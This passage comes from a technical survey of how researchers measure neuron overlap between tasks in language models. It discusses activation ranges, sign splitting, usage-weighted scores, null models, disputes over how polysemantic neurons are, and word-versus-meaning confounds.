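In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of separation. They used Llama-3.2-3B as released, and BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned on datasets for classifying film reviews (IMDB and SST2), emotions, news topics and 14 categories of encyclopaedia article (DBPedia-14). Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, mostly in the second-to-last layer, so the results may not carry over to feed-forward neurons.

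They first ranked neurons by average absolute activation for each class and kept the top 30%. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative IMDB reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. They count any neuron in both sets as polysemantic, which is a loose definition because it would include a neuron that responds to film reviews in general.

They then plotted each neuron's activations separately for each class and got roughly bell-shaped curves, often centred at different values. To test whether this difference matters to the model, they tried to erase one class at a time using two methods. The first set the class's top neurons to zero on every input. The second set a neuron to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that class. On DBPedia-14, both methods cut GPT-2's accuracy on the erased category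 by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.4 points with the first method and by only 1.5 points with the second.

Llama was much harder to treat this way. Accuracy on the other DBPedia-14 categories fell by 91 points with whole neurons and by 66 points even with ranges, probably because the curves overlap far more in Llama. Haider and colleagues measured how much the activations for two classes overlap in a neuron and reported how often the overlap was slight or heavy.

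| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News topics | 18% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All datasets together | 43% | 18% |

BERT and GPT-2 had been trained on these classes, which probably pushed the curves apart. Llama, which had not, is closer to the models in which people measure task overlap. The last row is the most encouraging for measuring task overlap, because clean separation is more common when the comparison includes classes from different datasets, which are more like different tasks. Some of that may come from differences in length and style between the datasets, though.

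To use ranges in an overlap score, a researcher could count a neuron as shared only if its activations on the two tasks overlap enough. This adds another cutoff, and the score would be sensitive to it. If ranges of plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations only had to touch, the test would reject almost nothing, because they touch unless the averages are more than five standard deviations apart. Two bell curves of equal width whose averages are two standard deviations apart share about a third of their area, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as the same use.

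Using ranges would also remove some real sharing. If a neuron's activation tracks the size of a number, a task that adds small numbers and a task that adds large ones would occupy different ranges of that neuron while using it for the same purpose. One of the Llama neurons that Haider and colleagues describe is hard to classify for this reason. Its activation is moderate on business news, lower on business stories that touch on world affairs or sport, and higher on stories about business software and chips. The neuron could encode several features, or one graded property, such as how much a story is about the technology industry.

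Activation ranges cannot reveal all polysemanticity, because a neuron can have the same activation for two features, as the on/off neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* does.

### Comparing signs

According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), a gated neuron adds its output vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. If two tasks activate the neuron with opposite signs, it has opposite effects on them, but a cutoff on absolute activation still counts it as shared.

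The sign of a neuron's activation affects the model's behavior. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that, in a small group of neurons, reversing the sign of negative activations did more damage than setting them to zero.

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron as two units, one for each sign, and this is easy to do here. In the simple model, if unrelated tasks use the two signs equally often and independently, each unit is active half as often as the original neuron. For narrow tasks, the expected Jaccard index then falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. The researcher has to split by the sign of the activation, not the sign of the attribution score, because a neuron with a negative activation can still support the right answer.

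Splitting a neuron into two units by the sign of its activation may not be enough, however. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". A gated activation is the product of two parts, so there are four combinations of signs. On 68% of tokens the gate part is positive and the other part is negative, so the activation is negative. The strongest of these cases usually come before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". On 17% of tokens both parts are negative, so the activation is positive, and in the strongest cases "again" is often the right next word. When both parts are positive, the activation is also positive, but the strongest cases have no obvious pattern. Splitting by sign would still merge the "again" cases with these unexplained ones.

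Splitting by sign can also break up a single computation. Suppose a neuron is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one, and its output vector favours "are" over "is". Both signs then serve one computation, tracking grammatical number. If one task contains only plural subjects and another only singular ones, a signed score will not count the neuron as shared.

### Discounting neurons that many tasks use

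Instead of looking more closely at each neuron, a researcher can give less weight to the neurons that turn up everywhere. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, did this for Llama-2-7B. They wanted the neurons behind particular facts, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions from six school subjects and in six languages. For each question, they kept the neurons with an attribution score above a fifth of the highest one. They then multiplied each neuron's score by

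log( number of questions / (number of questions that use the neuron + 1) )

Search engines use nearly the same weight to discount common words. With 500 questions and natural logarithms, a neuron that only one question uses gets a weight of 5.5. The weight is 0.7 if half the questions use the neuron and practically zero if all of them do. Finally, they removed every neuron that more than 30% of the questions used.

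Both steps made the selected neurons more specific. Chen and colleagues measured how much switching off a question's neurons changed the probability of the right answer, and divided that by the change on unrelated questions. For the school subjects, the ratio was 5.6 with both steps, 1.8 when they kept the common neurons, and 1.1 when they used plain attribution scores. For the language questions, the three ratios were 36.0, 8.5 and 2.2.

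They also identified the tokens that each common neuron promotes. Some neurons promote option letters such as "B" and "C", and others promote punctuation, words like "and", or the names of months. The option-letter neurons show why a high usage rate doesn't prove polysemanticity. Every question in the dataset required the model to answer with a letter, so a neuron that promotes "B" has the same job in biology and in geography. The two tasks do share that job, but it isn't the one that a researcher comparing subjects is interested in.

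The suppression experiments by Onami and colleagues support the same conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the top neurons for almost any task drove accuracy on nearly all seven tasks close to zero. When they removed the 316 neurons shared by all seven lists and switched off the rest of a list, only the task it came from suffered. The shared neurons make up just 6% of each list, but all seven tasks apparently needed them. They may have contributed little to reasoning, though. Accuracy on the everyday physics task fell to zero, whereas guessing between its two options would score 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

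The same problem makes the zero for GPT-OSS-20B hard to trust. Its accuracy on the physics task rose from 11% to 39% when Onami and colleagues switched off random neurons, so it seems to reflect answer format more than ability.

Other work supports the view that widely used neurons are necessary for performance. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that changing the neurons common to four tasks had consistent effects on all four. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared neurons by how many languages use them and found that switching off those shared by every language reduced accuracy the most. Discounting such neurons would make it easier to see what is specific to each task, but would give a worse estimate of how much computation the tasks share.

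Selecting specialised neurons from the start is a stricter form of discounting. The LAPE method, which *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses to find neurons for individual languages, records how often each neuron is active in each language and rescales that neuron's frequencies to sum to one. It then computes their entropy, which is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages and high if it is equally active in all of them. The method keeps the 1–5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after discarding those that are never strongly active. This is suitable for steering a model towards one language but not for measuring overlap, because the selection has already removed the neurons that many languages share. The filter therefore produces low overlap between the resulting sets, so this low overlap is not evidence that the model separates its languages.

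### Keeping usage rates in the null

A researcher can also keep the score and change the baseline it is compared with. Ecologists faced a similar choice when they used the Jaccard index to test whether two species tend to live in the same places. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* criticises a standard null model that assumes every species is present at half of all sites. Under that model, any two unrelated species have an expected index of 0.33, even though rare and common species need different baselines.

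If species stand for tasks and sites for neurons, that correction accounts for the size of each task's active set by giving tasks with larger sets a higher baseline. It does not account for neurons that many tasks use, which correspond to sites where many species live. To account for those, the null model has to preserve each neuron's usage rate as well as the size of each active set.

Shuffling can estimate how much two tasks would overlap by chance, given how many neurons each task uses and how many tasks use each neuron. The data go in a table with a row for each task and a column for each neuron, with a 1 wherever the neuron is in the task's active set. Each swap takes two tasks and two neurons where, of the two neurons, task A has only neuron 1 and task B has only neuron 2, and gives neuron 2 to A and neuron 1 to B. This keeps every row and column total the same. After many thousands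 of swaps, the table is random except for those totals, and the overlap between any two tasks in it is one draw from the null distribution. Repeating the procedure gives the expected overlap and a p-value for the observed overlap.

The invented network with unequal usage shows how this compares with discounting. It has 10,000 neurons, of which 1,000 are each active for half of all tasks and 9,000 are each active for one task in twenty. The first pair of tasks has nothing in common. The second pair uses 200 of the rarely used neurons for the same job, and the third uses 200 of the widely used neurons for the same job. All other overlap is accidental.

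| Score | Nothing in common | Same job in 200 rarely used neurons | Same job in 200 widely used neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Jaccard index | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard index with logarithmic weights | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Jaccard index without widely used neurons | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Plain index, corrected with the usage-preserving null | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The weights are log(1/u), and the last row is a chance-corrected index whose expected overlap comes from the usage-preserving null. Removing the widely used neurons makes a pair of tasks that shares a mechanism in those neurons indistinguishable from an unrelated pair. The logarithmic weights hide most of the difference between the two pairs. Correcting for chance with the usage-preserving null distinguishes the pairs and gives the unrelated pair a score of zero, so it is the best of these remedies for this network.

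The null still fails if the widely used neurons do the same job for every task that uses them. The 0.17 counted as accidental in the first column would then be real shared computation, and the null would wrongly subtract it. We can't tell from the active sets alone whether this is the case. The null only measures whether two tasks share more neurons than is usual for tasks in the collection.

The logarithmic weights of Chen and colleagues and the usage-preserving null both depend on neurons' usage rates, which change with the mix of tasks in the collection even when the model stays the same. The 46 tasks of Han and colleagues include 20 in formal reasoning but only 8 in language. A neuron used in every formal-reasoning task and no others has a usage rate of 0.43, while one used in every language task and no others has a rate of 0.17. The logarithmic weights would count the formal-reasoning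 neuron less than half as much as the language neuron. Under the usage-preserving null, arithmetic and logic would need a larger overlap than two grammar tasks to stand out.

The null also needs a fair number of tasks. With only two, every neuron in both sets has a usage rate of 1 and stays in both sets after any number of swaps, so the observed overlap always equals the expected one. Usage rates from other data are a poor substitute because neuron activity can change. *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) found that about 52% of the neurons first marked as frequently active in LLaMA2-70B varied in activity as the model continued generating text.

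## How polysemantic are neurons in current language models?

The amount of accidental overlap between unrelated tasks depends on how many unrelated jobs a typical neuron has. Until recently, most interpretability researchers assumed it had several. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published evidence that most neurons are simpler. Others dispute how much the evidence proves, largely because they disagree about what counts as one job.

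### Why neurons looked like mixtures

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as an example of a network mixing unrelated concepts in one neuron.

The most quoted figure for language models comes from a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

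A neuron can fail this test without being polysemantic. GPT-4 may have missed what the neuron's inputs have in common, or explained the strong activations correctly but the weak ones badly. The 1.7% therefore measures how often one labelling method worked, and the share of monosemantic neurons could be much higher.

### Cammarata's audit

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers misread the classic examples and that most neurons in modern models are understandable. He calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis, and it covers image models as well as language models.

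The language-model audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Between 80% and 90% of neurons would have one main job on each side. The 10% of poles without one main job affect 20% of neurons if they all belong to different neurons, and 10% if they come in pairs. A neuron with one main job on each side can still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

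Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL and, using modern AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so almost all of the gap between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools or a more lenient standard.

Better tools do seem to account for some of this. Qwen3-32B's audit notes describe a neuron that fires on text about the Titanic and also appeared to have unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr",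 so at least those two uses were the same.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, comes to detect related patterns during training, and can then extend to patterns related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step is small, but the final phrase does not contain the sequence "iy".

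Superposition may group features in a neuron almost arbitrarily, whereas under recursive generalization a neuron's functions are related through how they developed.

If neurons group material arbitrarily, false overlap would be spread fairly evenly across task pairs, apart from differences in how widely neurons are used, and a chance baseline could estimate it. If neurons instead pick up material similar to what they already respond to, false overlap would be concentrated among tasks whose material is already close. A spelling task might share the "iy" neuron with a home repair task, but it would be less likely to share neurons with translation from Korean. A chance baseline would then underestimate false overlap for the first pair and overestimate it for the second.

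The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

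That argument is a good one for image classifiers, but it transfers less directly to language models, which have to store a much wider range of facts and patterns. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers on theoretical grounds. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons would create too much interference, and that there is much more need for compression in the residual stream, the running vector that carries information from layer to layer. Even if Linsefors is right, a neuron could still have more than one function, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

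### How loosely can one job be defined?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

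Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one job or two depends on the definition. A strict reader would count the spelling pattern and the phrase as two jobs, while Cammarata counts the phrase as an offshoot of the spelling pattern. He also argues that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. With enough freedom to group meanings, it's hard for any neuron to fail the test. Mowshowitz similarly points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the model changed, the unit changed from neurons to poles, and the standard changed from explaining variance to identifying a main job.

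The same argument can be made about the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, because it also fires for fox faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which keeps the claim that the neuron detects cats and cars but gives the V shape as their common feature. The new description is persuasive because, unlike one invented only to join cats and cars, it also covers other inputs, including those that suppress the neuron.

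Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of test more widely. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model then made predictions from each description alone. It could tell text that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's activation token by token in its high range. Putting those simulated values back undid 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, measured against the most that a simulation could undo. The descriptions clearly capture much of what the neurons respond to, though a good description may still list two functions.

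Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped a neuron's firings by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used the output, rather than by whether the inputs seem similar. They called each group a "mode". Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

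Modes are a better basis than meanings for an overlap score. If two tasks activate a neuron through the same earlier neurons and use its output in the same way, they share more than the neuron itself, however a person would describe the inputs. A researcher could count a neuron as shared only when both tasks use the same mode. This would take much more work than comparing two lists of neurons, and the researcher would have to choose how similar two firings must be to be clustered into the same mode.

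Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that explaining some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. This matters for overlap because a neuron with a clear label can enter a task's active set for a reason the label leaves out. If the Colorado neuron is in the active sets for both geography and weather questions, the two tasks may not both be using information about Colorado.

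Other work starts from the view that many neurons mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that analyzes only a neuron's weights, without running the model. It uses the weights to score every token in the model's vocabulary. A neuron for one coherent concept tends to have a few extreme scores and many small ones, a distribution with high kurtosis. ROTATE searches for rotations of the weights that increase kurtosis, which separates the neuron into directions that are each closer to a single concept. The results can differ from those of an audit of activations, because a direction in the weights may rarely affect what the model does.

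### What a neuron adds to the output

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid part of the dispute by interpreting a neuron's effect, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of its inputs. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. By moving outputs from one layer to another, they also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

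This result is compatible with neurons that fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases.

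The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so it does not count a neuron that contributes different things on different occasions, which a neuron can do by changing sign. It is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons have several functions.

The John neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, and these negative activations produce "John". A rule that counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero would therefore leave the John neuron out of both tasks' active sets, even though both tasks depend on it.

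### When a shared neuron is a shared computation

If the V-shape explanation is right, a cat-recognition task and a car-recognition task that share that neuron also share a real computation, because both use the same information about shape. An overlap score should then count the neuron even though the tasks' subjects are unrelated, and removing it as polysemantic would make the score worse.

The John neuron is harder to classify. Questions about password tools and questions about the Gospels share the step that produces a name, but they may not share any of the steps that determine which name is right. Whether that makes the tasks related depends on how much of the computation the researcher cares about. A count of shared neurons gives the name-producing step the same weight as any other. One shared output neuron is weak evidence that the tasks use the same method, and several shared neurons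 leading up to the answer would be better evidence.

### How much sign and number of jobs matter

The table below uses an invented network to compare how much overlap is inflated under the competing views. Each task uses a random selection of jobs, and the two tasks share none. In every row, each task uses about 9.6% of the neurons. All jobs are unrelated, including those on the two poles of one neuron. The table gives the expected Jaccard index, first for neurons regardless of sign and then for poles.

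| Jobs in the network | Ignoring sign | Treating each pole as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Five on every pole | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| One on 90% of poles, two on the other 10% | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| One on every pole | 0.026 | 0 |

The middle row is more pessimistic than Cammarata's estimate, because he describes most poles with two jobs as having related jobs. Treating the poles separately still removes nearly all of the false overlap, while ignoring sign leaves two-thirds as much false overlap as in the network with ten jobs per neuron. So an audit that finds clean poles is no reason to trust an overlap score that ignores sign.

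Researchers could test whether each pole usually has one function by measuring the overlap between tasks that almost certainly share no computation, first counting whole neurons and then counting each pole as a separate unit. If poles usually have one function, accidental overlap should nearly vanish in the second count. If it falls only by about half, many poles probably have several functions, or the tasks share a routine step that the researchers overlooked.

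However, the two poles are sometimes related. In the V-shape neuron, pointed and round shapes push the activation in opposite directions, so the two signs may correspond to one property. If many neurons are like this, the column that ignores sign overstates the false overlap.

### Minor jobs at weak activations

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A low cutoff could count the Titanic neuron as shared between a task about famous shipwrecks and one about the history of engineering, while a higher cutoff might count it only for the shipwreck task. In the samples Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases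 were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

The weak activations also have less effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. In the groups of neurons they tested, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Much of the overlap that appears at a generous cutoff may therefore come from activations that barely affect the model's predictions.

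A top-k cutoff does not isolate those extremes, though, because it compares neurons with one another, while a percentile compares a neuron with its own usual range. Suppose neuron A normally varies between 0 and 10 and neuron B between 0 and 1. An activation of 3 is unremarkable for A, but it ranks above an activation of 0.9 in B, which is close to B's maximum. Selecting the highest activations can therefore include A when it is responding to a minor feature and exclude B when it is responding to its main one. A cutoff based on each neuron's own percentiles would avoid this, but it would treat every neuron as if it should be active equally often. Cammarata is wary of such standardisation and prefers to respect each neuron's natural range.

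The score used to select neurons may also help. *do we need sparsity afterall* profiled 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B and found that they pass an activation threshold on 10–25% of tokens. It also found more structured behaviour in neurons with high activation-times-gradient scores, which could look polysemantic on a single prompt but become interpretable across prompts with small differences. Attribution from minimal pairs may therefore select more neurons with a recognisable role than activation alone does, although a neuron can still have different recognisable roles in two tasks.

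### Differences between models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model with an unusual structure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, plus all the neurons in another expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that this rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, including those in that expert. Ranking all the active neurons together gives the same loss with 12% kept.

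The same post applies the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Two random sets containing those shares of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.23 in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest. Overlap can therefore fall from a small model to a large one because activity is sparser, even if the tasks are equally related in both.

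Increasing model size could also reduce overlap by making neurons more specific. If a small language model has one neuron for all vehicles and a large one has separate neurons for cars and ships, questions about cars will share fewer neurons with questions about ships in the large model. This can happen even if neither model has polysemantic neurons. Cammarata observed this kind of splitting in his image models, and he expects larger language models to have more specific neurons too.

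In mixture-of-experts models, the router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of the apparent selectivity. The post does not extend this result to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. When measuring task overlap, it makes sense to compare the experts that two tasks use before comparing their neurons, because tasks routed to different experts will share few expert neurons, however polysemantic those neurons are.

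## What else makes unrelated tasks share neurons?

Two unrelated tasks can share a neuron that responds to only one feature. If both sets of prompts contain the word "bank", or end with "Answer:", the neurons that respond to that text can end up in both active sets. These neurons aren't polysemantic, so splitting neurons into units that each respond to one feature won't remove the overlap. The researcher has to control the prompts or change what the score measures.

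### One word with two meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied the simplest version of this problem. Polysemy is when a word has several meanings, such as "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river. A neuron that fires for both meanings may only be detecting the word, even though it appears to mix two unrelated concepts.

To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. These invented examples show the design, with the target words in bold.

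| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | The **bank** approved the loan / Her **bank** raised its fees | The **bank** approved the loan / We sat on the muddy **bank** |
| Different word | The **bank** approved the loan / The **lender** wanted collateral | The **bank** approved the loan / The **violin** needed strings |

They recorded the feed-forward neurons at the last token of the target word and compared each pair of sentences in three ways. Cosine similarity compares the two lists of activations. The Jaccard index compares the two sets of active neurons, where a neuron is active if the size of its activation is above the sentence's median. Magnitude divergence is the average difference in activation across the neurons active in both sentences, so a lower value means a closer match. Because the median rule puts half of all neurons in every set, even random sets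 of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33.

The lexical contribution ratio combines the average similarities of the four kinds of pair:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

Suppose sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds s. The ratio R is then (w − s)/(w + s). It is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if only the word contributes. The word's share of the added similarity is (1 + R)/2, so a ratio of 0.29 means that the word supplies about 65% of it, not 29%.

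Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, a collection in which human annotators had labelled the meaning of each word. They used 407 nouns and verbs, 251 of which had a synonym with enough sentences, and nine models from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B. In every model, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning, and the ratio was 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to 65%.

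Some of this is inevitable, because a model begins by looking up a vector for each token that is the same whatever the token means. The ratio for those vectors alone is 0.71 in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first layer exceeds this baseline, which would mean that the network amplifies the word's effect, but in GPT-2 the excess is only 0.02. The last layer is more informative, because the word still outweighs the meaning there.

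Reading order may explain part of that. GPT-2 reads only the text before the target word, so in a sentence that starts with "The bank", nothing yet indicates which kind of bank is meant. But reading order is not the full explanation, because BERT reads the whole sentence and its ratio still doesn't fall below 0.21. The result also doesn't depend on SemCor's old texts, since GPT-2's ratio was higher with Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, falling from 0.98 to 0.57.

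### Do the shared neurons carry meaning?

Ait Hou and Hwa then classified individual neurons. For each word, they took the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two meanings and divided it by the standard deviation. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2, and sense-blind if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median neuron. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective in any layer.

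This classification alone can't show that sense-blind neurons detect words, because a neuron unrelated to the word would also fail to separate its meanings. So the researchers separately identified word detectors, without using the meaning labels, as neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. Of these, 67% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. With ten sentences per meaning, roughly the average here, a neuron that ignores meaning completely would score below 0.5 only about 72% of the time. The true share of word detectors that ignore meaning could therefore be well above 67%.

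To test what the neurons do, the researchers replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with their dataset averages, and did this for 53 words. The table shows the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
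| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing selective neurons mostly harmed the matching meaning, while replacing sense-blind ones had very little effect. The model may still use the word's form, because all the groups, including the random one, identified the word with about 85% accuracy, so plenty of other neurons could make up for the missing ones. If each word detector matters this little, attribution scores should rank most of them low, and word detectors should add more to the overlap between unrelated tasks when active sets are based on activation. The contrast was weaker in larger models. Replacing selective neurons changed the output 3–5 times as much as replacing the others in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2–2.1 times as much at 12–13 billion.

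### Word features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do not remove the effect. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa counted the dictionary features that fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either meaning. Between 18% and 36% of these features did not distinguish the meanings, depending on the layer and the model (GPT-2 or Pythia-410M). In GPT-2's first layer, an average word had about 34 active features, 10 of which did not distinguish its meanings. A dictionary four times as large gave similar percentages. This is to be expected if the autoencoder is working properly, since the presence of the word "bank", in either sense, is a coherent feature.

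Some sense-blind features may be unrelated to word form. One GPT-2 feature, number 5132, was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that responds the same way to 232 words can't identify which one is present. It looks more like the dense features that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports in Gemma 2 2B. Those features fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some of them track parts of speech or position in the text. The 18–36% is therefore better read as the share of features that fail to separate two meanings than as the share that detect words.

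### From words to tasks

Ait Hou and Hwa also propose a correction that lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if it is a word detector. The correction reclassifies 6.5% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. But it requires a label for the meaning of the target word in every sentence, which few datasets have. An alternative that needs a list of synonyms instead of these labels is to remove the directions of activation that separate words from their synonyms. Removing 20 directions lowered GPT-2's ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 on the words tested, and removing 50 made shared meaning count for more than shared words.

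These numbers don't apply directly to tasks, because the study compares single words in sentences, while a task's active set summarises many prompts and often uses attribution scores. Researchers can still use the design for tasks by replacing the word with the prompt template and the meaning with the computation.

For example, a researcher could test two computations, adding two numbers and repeating the second number, with two templates each. For addition, the templates could be "Rule: add the numbers. Input: 3, 5. Output:" and "If you add the numbers 3 and 5, you get". Each of the four combinations gets its own active set of 1,000 neurons. To compare sets with the same template and computation, the researcher splits the prompts in half and finds the active set for each half. The counts of shared neurons below are invented.

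| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same template | 750 | 450 |
| Different template | 350 | 150 |

Without the full table, adding would look more closely related to repeating in the same template (450 shared neurons) than to adding in another template (350). Sharing a template adds 400 neurons to the overlap if the computation is the same and 300 if it is different, an average of 350. Sharing a computation adds 300 if the template is the same and 200 if it is different, an average of 250. The template therefore supplies 350 of the 600 added neurons, or 58%. The equivalent of the lexical contribution ratio is (450 − 350)/(750 − 150), or 0.17.

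To test whether two other tasks are related, the researcher would put one in each template, measure the overlap, then swap the templates and measure again. If the tasks share clearly more than the 150 neurons that unrelated computations share across templates, the template can't be the reason. Both tasks also need the same answer, since neurons that produce "8" would otherwise help to separate the computations. For example, adding 3 and 5 could be paired with repeating the second number in "3, 8", because both give 8.

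The drawback is that every task needs several templates, and some tasks only make sense in one. The design also assumes that the model performs the same computation in both templates, which can be false even when the task has the same name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for answering questions about the first entity in a prompt. Its faithfulness, a measure of how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, was 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity. Low overlap between two versions of a task may therefore reflect different wording or the model using a different computation.

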